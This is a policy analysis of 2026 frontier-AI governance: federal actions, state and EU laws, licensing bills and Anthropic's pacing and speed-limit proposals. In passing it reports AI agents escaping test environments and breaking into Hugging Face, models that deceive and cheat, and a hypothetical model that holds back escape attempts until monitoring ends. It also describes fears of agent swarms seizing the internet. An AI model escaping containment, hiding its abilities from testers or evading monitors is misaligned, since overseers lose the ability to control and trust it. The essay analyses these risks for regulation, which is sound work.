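Conner doesn't object to the government having some power of this kind. He allows that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. He worries that officials can use the power secretly and selectively. They could, for example, let one political party's committee have a powerful model before an election and keep it from the other's, or hold back a company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear,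 and grounded in technical facts". The two sides of this dispute disagree mainly about whether the power should exist before there are rules for using it. Bills in Congress would start to supply those rules.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the signatories consider it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's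 AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

The agreement originally had no dates. The companies settled on some in early December at a meeting with the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*), which had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Under the schedule described in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of an independent board committee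 to review compliance.

This is more than the companies had jointly promised before, and an auditor could be useful if the company gives it real access. But the company hires the auditor, and no date is set for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The published deadlines include no penalty for missing them and don't give the auditor or the task force power to hold back a model. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list of signatories.

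The promises might have some indirect legal force. American consumer law forbids companies to deceive the public, so the Federal Trade Commission could conceivably bring a case against a signatory that falsely claimed to have completed an audit. But that law wouldn't stop a company that honestly reported poor results from carrying on.

Unlike the June interventions, the Accord imposes duties on a schedule, so nobody has to discover a dangerous capability first. A similar schedule could in principle govern development too, for example by requiring a completed audit before each new training run, but the companies haven't agreed to anything like that.

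### What the states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California therefore receives information about internal use, which the federal order largely leaves alone, but the companies write the summaries themselves.

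Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control over a model counts only if it kills or injures someone, so the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face probably wouldn't have qualified on that ground. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An engineer deciding whether an escaped agent had "deceived" anyone would face the kind of dispute over thresholds that critics of reactive rules expect.

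The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum compared with the hundreds of millions a training run can cost. The law gives no official the power to halt a model's training or sale.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have made the first judgement about whether a risk was unreasonable, but a prosecutor could have challenged it. The governor and legislators later agreed to amendments that removed the ban. The amended law, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar to California's frontier AI law but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Illinois has also added a frontier AI law, SB 315.

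### The European Union's recall power

Of these governments, only the European Union has a statute that lets officials take a frontier model off the market because of the risks it poses. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that level, or of learning that it will, so the Commission can find out about a model that is still in training. The developer must also test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

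Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. It can also ask a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these measures requests, but a company that ignores one can face a fine. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could therefore be fined up to €900 million.

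The Commission can withdraw a model only from the European market. If Heron's maker were based in California, the Commission could stop it from selling Heron in Europe, but the company could keep improving the model at home. Losing European sales would hurt, and some developers would change a model to avoid it. But a company that believed Heron would soon help it build something far more valuable might give up those sales for a while.

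The Commission may soon test how early its powers apply before an AI model reaches the market. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents escaped from test environments. The Commission had already asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026).

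Some lawyers argue that the EU AI Act doesn't apply to such testing, because it exempts research, testing and development that take place before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. On this reading, the exemption covers the testing during which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory. OpenAI never meant its agents to leave the laboratory, so their reaching another company's servers may not count. The Commission might have a stronger argument based on models already on sale, whose developers have a continuing duty to manage systemic risk. That argument would depend heavily on which model the agents used, and on whether an unreleased version counts as the same model as the one customers use.

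The lawyers' reading of the text is plausible, and the exemption has an understandable purpose, since few legislators want to supervise every experiment in a university laboratory. Under that reading, though, the Commission could recall a frontier model that misbehaved after release but, oddly, would have no authority over an unreleased one that broke into a company in Europe during a test.

### What officials could have done about Heron

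Suppose Heron's maker is American and sells in Europe, and that all of today's rules were already in force when it started training Heron.

| Step | Who would find out | What they could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts (March) | The European Commission, once the company knew that Heron would pass 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing |
| Hacking ability appears (August) | The US government, if the company chose to tell it | At most, foreign employees' access to the weights |
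| Internal use (September) | California, in a periodic summary of risks | At most, foreign employees' access to the weights |
| Sale (December) | Everyone | The US government could request a delay or try export controls, and the Commission could restrict sales in Europe |
| Training of the next model, Egret (January) | The European Commission again | Nothing |
| Attack on the hospitals (February) | Everyone | Further sales of Heron |

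The export controls and the European market powers can block a release, at least for a time. A White House request can delay one if the company cooperates. The executive order and the state laws mainly supply information, and the Accord may too if its auditors publish anything. These measures are all useful, and someone concerned mainly with criminals misusing a finished model could reasonably conclude that governments gained real power in 2026.

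The power to block releases gives governments little control over the pace of AI development. The table has no entry that would make the company wait before training Egret, even after the hospitals had shut down. Blocking a release can slow a developer indirectly, because sales help to pay for chips and investors dislike products that can be withdrawn suddenly. The effect is probably small when the block is short. If Anthropic had stopped all development for the 18 days that its models were offline, and capability was doubling every four months, it would have ended up about 10% less capable than it would otherwise have been. Since the order left it free to keep training, the real loss was presumably much smaller. A company with fewer customers to serve can also use its spare chips to train the next model.

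## Licensing: permission before training, internal use or release

A licensing law could have made Heron's maker wait before training Egret, something no official can do today. How much control licensing gives people depends on which step needs permission, what the company has to prove, and whether the authority is able to refuse.

### One application from start to finish

Suppose Congress had created such an authority before Heron existed, and Heron's maker needed separate licences to train the model, use it internally and release it. The law covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The company plans to use 3 × 10²⁶, so it knows months before March that it must apply.

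Because there is no model to test yet, the company can submit only its security plans, forecasts of Heron's abilities based on smaller models, and a list of the tests it will run and the results that would make it stop. The authority grants the licence but forbids internet access during training and asks for test results every month.

In August those tests show that Heron can break into well-defended networks. The company still wants its engineers to start using Heron in September, so it files a safety case. This begins with a claim, such as "our engineers can use Heron for a year without it breaking into anyone else's systems", which the company splits into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that an outsider can check. The company has to argue that its safeguards would hold, because the August tests have ruled out the simplest argument, that Heron isn't capable of the harm.

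| Claim | Evidence | What an assessor might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Heron can't reach the internet | It failed 300 times out of 300 when testers told it to try | Did it try as hard as it could? |
| Monitors would notice an escape | They caught 99% of the escapes that staff acted out | Would Heron's escapes look like the staff's? |
| Someone would stop it in time | An outside examiner watched Ingrid Holm stop a run in 20 minutes | What could Heron do in 20 minutes? |
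| Nobody could steal it | Hired hackers failed to copy the weights | Would a government's hackers fail too? |

After 300 sessions without an escape, the company can be 95% confident only that Heron would escape in fewer than one session in a hundred. If Heron's chance of escaping in any one session is p, and the sessions are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes in 300 sessions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. At 100,000 sessions a year, a rate just under 1% would mean up to 1,000 escapes. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 sessions without an escape.

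Monitoring greatly reduces the number of unnoticed escapes. If the monitors miss 1%, then 10 out of 1,000 escapes go unnoticed. But this assumes that the monitors catch Heron as reliably as they caught the staff who imitated it, and a model that recognises tests might make its best attempts only after testing ends. A safety case can't remove such assumptions, but it puts them in writing so that an independent team can challenge them.

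Suppose that team finds a way out that the company missed, through a tool that installs software updates, and the company closes it. The authority then grants a six-month licence for 200 engineers to use Heron, provided they don't use it to design Egret. In December the company applies to sell Heron, and this time its argument has to address what customers might do with it. The authority allows sales only to organisations that defend computer networks, and requires a new application if the company changes Heron substantially. If criminals still get hold of Heron in February, the authority can suspend every licence the company holds, including any for Egret.

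### Before training, before use or before release

A government that wanted only one of these licences would have to choose between good evidence and early control.

| Licence | What the authority can examine | What it can prevent | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To train | Plans, forecasts and security | The model's existence | Abilities that nobody forecast |
| For internal use | A working model | Its use in building the next one | Accidents during training and testing |
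| To release | A working model and its safeguards for customers | Sales and publication of the weights | Everything the company does with the model in-house |

A licence required only for release would not cover models that a company keeps for internal use. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer think anyone can safely release them. One idea under discussion is to keep future frontier models for internal use only. A company that did this would never need a release licence, even if it used its best model for AI research for years.

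A release licence could even encourage companies to keep their best models in-house and use them to build better ones, if selling a model required six months of review and using it internally required none. The accounts in Mills's article are anonymous, and a model that is too dangerous to sell may be safe enough for a small team to use. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson also said that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. A training licence could make such delays compulsory for every developer.

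A licence for internal use might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in either. A company has to test its model to get the evidence for its application, so the law can't reasonably forbid testing until the application succeeds. Any conditions on testing therefore have to come with the licence to train. This means the authority has to act before there is a model to examine, and it will sometimes delay harmless projects because of a forecast.

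### Medicines, aircraft and reactors

Other industries have needed permission for dangerous products for decades. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take three American regulators as possible models for AI licensing: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

The FDA regulates new drugs in stages. A company must apply before it first gives a new drug to people, then wait 30 days, during which the FDA can stop the trial. The company tests the drug on a few volunteers, then on larger groups of patients, and needs approval before selling it. Mark and Scher think a similar sequence for AI would reduce the number of unexpected risks that appear after approval, because the regulator would deal with the developer at every stage.

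But a drug trial tests a fixed product against a defined outcome. Researchers give one group of patients a blood-pressure drug and another a placebo, then compare their blood pressure. The molecule doesn't change during the trial, and it can't detect that it is being tested. Developers update AI models almost weekly, according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025). People also use the same model to write poems, diagnose illnesses and attack computer networks, and no single measurement could show that it was safe across all these uses.

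Drug approval is also slow, typically taking seven or eight years. If Heron's maker finished a new model every ten months, it would finish about nine more during a review that long.

Aircraft certification fits AI better in some ways. The FAA approves a design and then separately approves the manufacturer to produce copies of it, and AI developers similarly run many copies of one model. Its engineers also look for ways a complicated machine might fail, rather than rely on a single trial. But the FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking for it.

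Certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. It made the software much more powerful during development, but key FAA staff didn't fully understand the change when the agency certified the aircraft. Boeing had also presented the MAX as a new version of a 1960s design, so it didn't need to have the whole aircraft certified from scratch. The FAA let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, in October 2018. It grounded the aircraft in March 2019, after a second crash and after many other countries had acted, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

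The FAA had the legal power to refuse to certify the MAX, but it relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed to use that power well. An AI authority that relied on a company's own safety case would be in the same position. Developers would also have a reason to call a new model an update to an old one.

The drug and aircraft comparisons don't cover what happens before release. A drug or an aircraft in storage harms nobody, so regulators can reasonably concentrate on the point at which people start using it. Frontier models can cause harm while their makers are still testing them. In this respect they are more like nuclear reactors, which need a permit for construction and a licence for operation. Mark and Scher compare the accident-prevention features that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires with keeping a model off the internet and protecting its weights from theft. However,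 engineers know far more about how a reactor might fail than anyone knows about how Heron might fail.

### Amodei's proposal

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a system of this kind, under which his own company would need approval. In June 2026, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for regulation of frontier AI modelled on agencies like the FAA. Anthropic had previously supported laws that mainly required transparency, because it was unclear what form the risks would take, but Amodei now thinks the risks have arrived. He wants qualified third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

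He also thinks the most powerful systems may soon resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and might then need stricter rules. But he doesn't want governments to "get ahead of" themselves by adopting those rules now, so his position on pace is still largely reactive.

The duties in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to engage an independent evaluator with access to their most capable models. To stop developers from choosing the least demanding evaluator, an agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

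The framework is much less definite about the power to block a model. Its options for lawmakers include one that would require the agency to go to court and another that would prevent it from acting on its own assessment of the risk. Whereas the FAA must certify an aircraft before it can carry passengers, a model could apparently go on sale under the framework unless the agency found a violation, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. The framework also leaves unclear whether the agency could stop a company from using a model internally, and it doesn't require permission to train one.

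Even so, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a company statement with the same title as Amodei's essay, said the proposed blocking power went beyond current law and the proposals then in Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would license the organisations that check frontier developers, but not the models. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier's work would cover internal use as well as release, and it would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months.

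One clause provides that a large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This resembles a licence to train, but the developer only has to pay a fee and file a statement of the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and doesn't have to show that anything is safe.

The bill's power comes mainly from its emergency orders. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewing an order would require a new finding. Disobeying an order could cost a company $10 million a day. A verifier that discovered such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

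However, the Secretary would have to justify the order if the company asked for a hearing, so the burden of proof would stay with the government. After the attack on the hospitals, the Secretary could have stopped work on Egret only by showing that Egret itself presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That would be very hard to show for a model that had barely started training.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomes the power to halt a dangerous model but objects that the bill lets developers make the first decision about releasing one. This objection is stronger because the bill treats a risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could justify a lot of risk that way.

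LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed the bill as pending in a House committee in September. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. A stricter bill would probably be harder to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while modest ones close to existing industry practice had become law.

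### What the US Constitution allows

A licensing system would need a statute because, as Mark and Scher explain, courts since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) have expected clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political significance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the law. If Congress wanted the licensing agency to control training or internal use, the statute would need to cover them clearly.

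Free speech is a harder problem. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the First Amendment protects software or the text that AI models produce. Mark and Scher think it probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. They expect it to protect text that people create with a model. To be safe, they advise lawmakers to assume strong protection and treat a licence as an "administrative prior restraint", meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Courts generally accept such a requirement only if it has four safeguards:

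- clear standards for approving or refusing an application
- a prompt decision
- a chance to challenge that decision in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

Requiring the government to justify every refusal conflicts with one of the main reasons for licensing, because an unclear test result may then count in the company's favour.

Congress could partly avoid this by writing specific requirements into the law, such as a safety case that survives an independent attack. The government would then have to show only that the company hadn't met the requirement, not that the model was dangerous. Courts might also decide that the law regulates conduct rather than speech, in which case the four safeguards wouldn't be necessary. Mark and Scher think this is possible, but that some tests, such as those for help with biological weapons, would probably still count as regulating speech.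 A licence for internal use should be easier to defend than one for release, since a company that uses a model in-house isn't publishing anything.

An AI company could probably expect a hearing before its licence was withdrawn. In *Bell v. Burson* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia couldn't suspend an uninsured driver's licence after an accident without first holding a hearing on whether he might be liable. But courts let officials act before a hearing in an emergency, for example to seize diseased food, so the authority might be able to suspend Heron's licence immediately if it had good evidence of imminent danger. Mark and Scher also recommend licences that expire, because a company with a permanent licence would have a stronger claim to keep it.

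Ordinary procedure may be as much of an obstacle as the Constitution. Before an agency can adopt a significant rule, the White House budget office can take 90 days to review the draft, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and the final review can take another 90. That is up to eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. If capability doubled every four months, it would quadruple in those eight months. Getting approval to collect the necessary information from companies can add around seven months.

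Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt an AI authority from most of these requirements. They are probably right that the authority couldn't keep its tests current otherwise. But public comment is one of the few chances people outside the industry have to object to a rule, so the exemption would make the authority faster but somewhat less legitimate.

### Who would do the checking

An authority also needs people who can assess a safety case. The Institute for Security and Technology reviewed a federal framework that would require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's testing centre, to evaluate a model before its release. But the centre couldn't block the release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. With too few staff, it would let models through without finishing its tests. If the law instead made developers wait until the evaluation was finished,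 the same shortage could stop releases altogether, and courts might object to the lack of a prompt decision.

One draft bill would give the centre $100 million a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This is less than it costs to develop a single leading model. Ball warns that Congress might underfund even a popular programme. His example is the agency that enforces export controls on AI chips, which has struggled with outdated computers and too little funding. But he accepts that the American and British AI safety institutes managed to hire capable people. Fees from developers could cover some of the cost, although an agency that depends on the industry for income may be slower to refuse developers permission.

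Ball also worries about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates. This can happen without corruption, because officials who know less than the companies tend to defer to them, as the FAA did to Boeing. He is at least as concerned about other interest groups, such as lawyers and doctors, who might press a central AI regulator to protect their jobs by requiring a licensed professional to check a model's work. Amodei's proposal would make that harder, because the government could block a model only for one of the four dangers on his list.

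People often suspect large AI companies of wanting licences to keep smaller competitors out. The suspicion is reasonable when the proposal comes from Anthropic, but the proposal's thresholds would exempt most small companies. The bigger problem may be that a threshold set at today's frontier will cover ordinary models in a few years, including those of companies that can't afford the paperwork.

A fixed compute threshold can also miss dangerous models. Ball notes that many thresholds missed the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from post-training. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by three quarters each year, matching the ability of a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 5 × 10²⁵ next year, and the FRONTIER Act would not cover the new model. The Act counts post-training towards its threshold, which helps, but officials can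 only raise the threshold, not lower it. Ball would rather regulate companies than models. This would let an authority look at everything a leading developer does, though it could miss a small company that made an unexpected advance.

### Private regulators

Ball opposes a central regulator. He proposes that a government commission license several private organisations to set safety standards, and that AI developers choose whether to join one. A developer that met its organisation's standards would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball expects competition among the organisations to produce better and cheaper methods.

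Competition could also reward the most lenient organisation. Ball answers that if the commission revoked an organisation's licence for negligence, all of its clients would lose their legal protection at once, so developers would have a reason to avoid careless organisations. The incentive is clever, but it works only if the commission is willing to expose several major companies to lawsuits because of one company's failure.

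The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this approach by licensing competing verifiers, but requires the largest developers to use one. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he wrote his paper, praises the bill for not writing a single testing method into law. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, likes its flexibility for similar reasons. Both have a point, because an agency can take a long time to change a rule. Private verifiers may also find it easier to hire experts.

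Private organisations are a much less convincing replacement for the power to refuse. Ball's system is voluntary, and its main penalty is the loss of protection from lawsuits. A developer that cared more about building the next model than about being sued could leave. Ball says that absolute control over AI development isn't achievable, and aims for "a modicum of order" instead. Someone who shares that aim may find his system sufficient, but it wouldn't let anyone make Heron's maker wait.

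Open-weight and foreign models are difficult for both kinds of regulator. Nobody can recall published weights, so the authority would have to treat publication as a separate and final decision, and ask for stronger evidence than for a model the company could switch off. A foreign developer that never applied for a licence could lose access to American customers, but an American licensing requirement couldn't stop it from training.

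### When a licence changes the pace

A licence slows development only if the developer has to wait for it. Suppose a review takes R months, and the company can apply A months before it wants to start. If the authority approves the application,

delay = R − A, or zero if A is larger than R

Heron's maker wants to start training Egret in January. If a training licence requires only plans and forecasts, the company can apply in September, and a three-month review will finish in December. The process may improve the company's security, but it won't delay Egret.

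Now suppose the application must include three months of results from Heron's internal use, which began in September. The company can't apply until December, so Egret starts in March, two months late. The authority would gain much more control if it could refuse to license Egret until reviewers had found out whether Heron can copy itself out of the company's servers. The delay would then depend on how long that took.

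A release licence would have much less effect. A three-month review would delay Heron's release from December to March, but the company could still start training Egret in January.

Even a licence to train would be mostly paperwork if the authority approved applications automatically at a deadline or let the company describe Egret as an update to Heron. A low refusal rate wouldn't prove that the authority was doing either, since companies might fix or withdraw weak applications before a decision.

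If the authority really could refuse a license, licensing would also help with the problem that led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause alone. Every developer in the country would face the same requirement, so a careful company wouldn't lose ground to a careless domestic rival by waiting, though it could still fall behind one abroad.

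## Waiting periods and capability limits that slow the frontier

Under a speed limit, a company that finishes a new frontier model must wait a fixed time, set in advance, before using it to build a more capable one. A licence, by contrast, delays a company only if the review takes longer than the company planned for. Speed limits are one form of what people in the industry call "pacing", which means slowing AI progress without stopping it.

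Some supporters of pacing would accept faster progress than today's. The staff letter about tools for pacing eventually drew over 1,300 signatures from employees of frontier companies, according to IFP, an American think tank. One signatory was Dean Ball, who favours private regulators. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a comment in which Ball explained that he and most of the signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Suppose capability now doubles every four months, and self-improving AI would soon cut that to one month. A rule that kept the doubling time at two months would fit Ball's description, though AI would be advancing twice as fast as it is now.

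### Amodei's three steps and five principles

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on the industry to slow down, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, which worried him because a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could do far more damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

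Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have used the time well. Learning about dangerous AI from the models of that period would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can now study these behaviors directly. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

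His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators ongoing access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
3. Democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

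Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Rosenbacke and colleagues record that Sam Altman did the same for OpenAI, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. In June, OpenAI had already argued in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, not any single company, should determine the pace of AI. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, recalls that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dissented and that Washington called the idea a hoax.

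In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five principles, which Parekh summarises:

- Risk assessments: a company assesses the risks whenever it starts training a frontier model or using one internally.
- Testing and audits: the government or licensed third parties test models, and can block internal training as well as releases.
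- Embedded evaluators: every company has to accept them.
- A speed limit: a company waits before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- Pacing: a company can't train or deploy models beyond certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

This is much stricter than Amodei's proposal in June, which would have let the government block releases but didn't require permission to train. He still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, though he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

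The speed limit addresses recursive self-improvement. Amodei wants to draw a line somewhere between its weak forms, which companies have used for years, and a loop that runs without any human involvement or understanding. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes him suggesting a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could later lengthen substantially.

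### What Anthropic did without a law

Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can use the model during that time. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident caused the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if progress is unsatisfactory. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving over 100 more. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models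 until it has better filters against misuse.

The six-week delay probably sets Anthropic back more than the other measures. If capability doubled every four months and all work stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would be about 21% less capable than without the delay. The real figure must be lower, since only pretraining had to wait. The pause in releases doesn't stop Anthropic from using its models in-house. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic has disclosed test results for three unreleased models from August, September and November, and the newest scores well above its best public model.

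The 14-day wait is harder to defend as a serious restraint. Constantin notes that it came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of commercial pressure. Investors weren't alarmed, since Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, but that might only mean they expected the measures to change very little.

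Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei is proposing to slow to 85 when he should stop the car. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do. He argues that someone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take any chance to delay doing so. That principle is persuasive if one company's delay would delay the disaster, but weaker if a less careful rival would reach the same point a few weeks later.

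Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the strategy behind these measures. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and competition for staff and customers leads other companies to copy them. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this, but he objects that Anthropic also has to race towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages others to race too. He argues that this is a bad bargain if even Anthropic's best practices are inadequate.

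Amodei acknowledges the tension and admits that his strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. Mowshowitz stresses the second point because it suggests that Anthropic could slow down and keep some of its influence. He thinks Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good choices can make the risks very small. They agree on much of the law, though. Both want states to remain free to adopt stricter rules and companies to stay liable for the harm they cause.

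### What a wait costs

A wait costs a company less time than its length suggests, because research continues with the older model. Let W be the length of the wait in days. Let s be the speed of research with the older model, as a fraction of its speed with the new one. During the wait, the company does as much as it could have done in sW days with the new model, so

time lost = W − sW = W(1 − s)

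If s is 0.7, meaning that research with the older model goes 70% as fast, a 14-day wait sets research back about 4 days and a 90-day wait sets it back 27. The true value of s could be quite different, and it would vary between companies.

| Wait | Days lost if s = 0.9 | If s = 0.7 | If s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.4 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| 60 days | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| 90 days | 9 | 27 | 63 |

An s of 0.9 might describe a company whose researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips. An s of 0.3 would mean that the new model more than triples the speed of research. A speed limit therefore slows research only a little when each new model helps slightly, and much more when recursive self-improvement is strong. This makes the limit easier for sceptics to accept, since it would hardly slow anything down if their view of AI is right.

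Häggström calculates that 14-day waits would gain 84 days in total if there were six more generations of Claude before Anthropic lost control and no progress happened during the waits. He considers both assumptions optimistic. If progress continued at 70% of its normal pace during the waits (s = 0.7), six 14-day waits would gain only 25 days, and six 90-day waits would gain 162. Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but at that pace, six waits would each have to last about 200 days to gain one year.

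The effect of a waiting period depends on how often a company finishes new models. If it finished one every 60 days, it would lose 7% of its research time to a 14-day wait before its engineers could use each model. It would lose 30% to a 60-day wait, because its engineers would always be using the previous model. Under a 90-day wait, they would sometimes be two models behind.

These figures also help to explain why Anthropic might accept a longer wait only if its rivals did too. A single 90-day wait would set the company back 27 days, less than the six-week training delay it has already chosen. But the lost time would add up to 108 days after four models, and Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

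The formula doesn't account for what people do during the wait. Safety researchers would have the new model to themselves, which is a benefit even if capability research barely slows. But a fixed wait ends on schedule, whatever they find. In the earlier example of Heron and its successor, Egret, reviewers took four months to answer six questions about hacking and self-copying. A 90-day wait would have ended a month too soon unless the agency had extended it. The company could also spend the wait preparing experiments, then have Heron run them all on day 91.

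### When a model counts as more capable

Amodei's proposed wait applies to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone has to decide what is significant. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives capability scores of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later model o3. If the law required a wait whenever a model scored more than 6 points above the one before it, a company could cover the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 in four steps of 5.5 and never have to wait.

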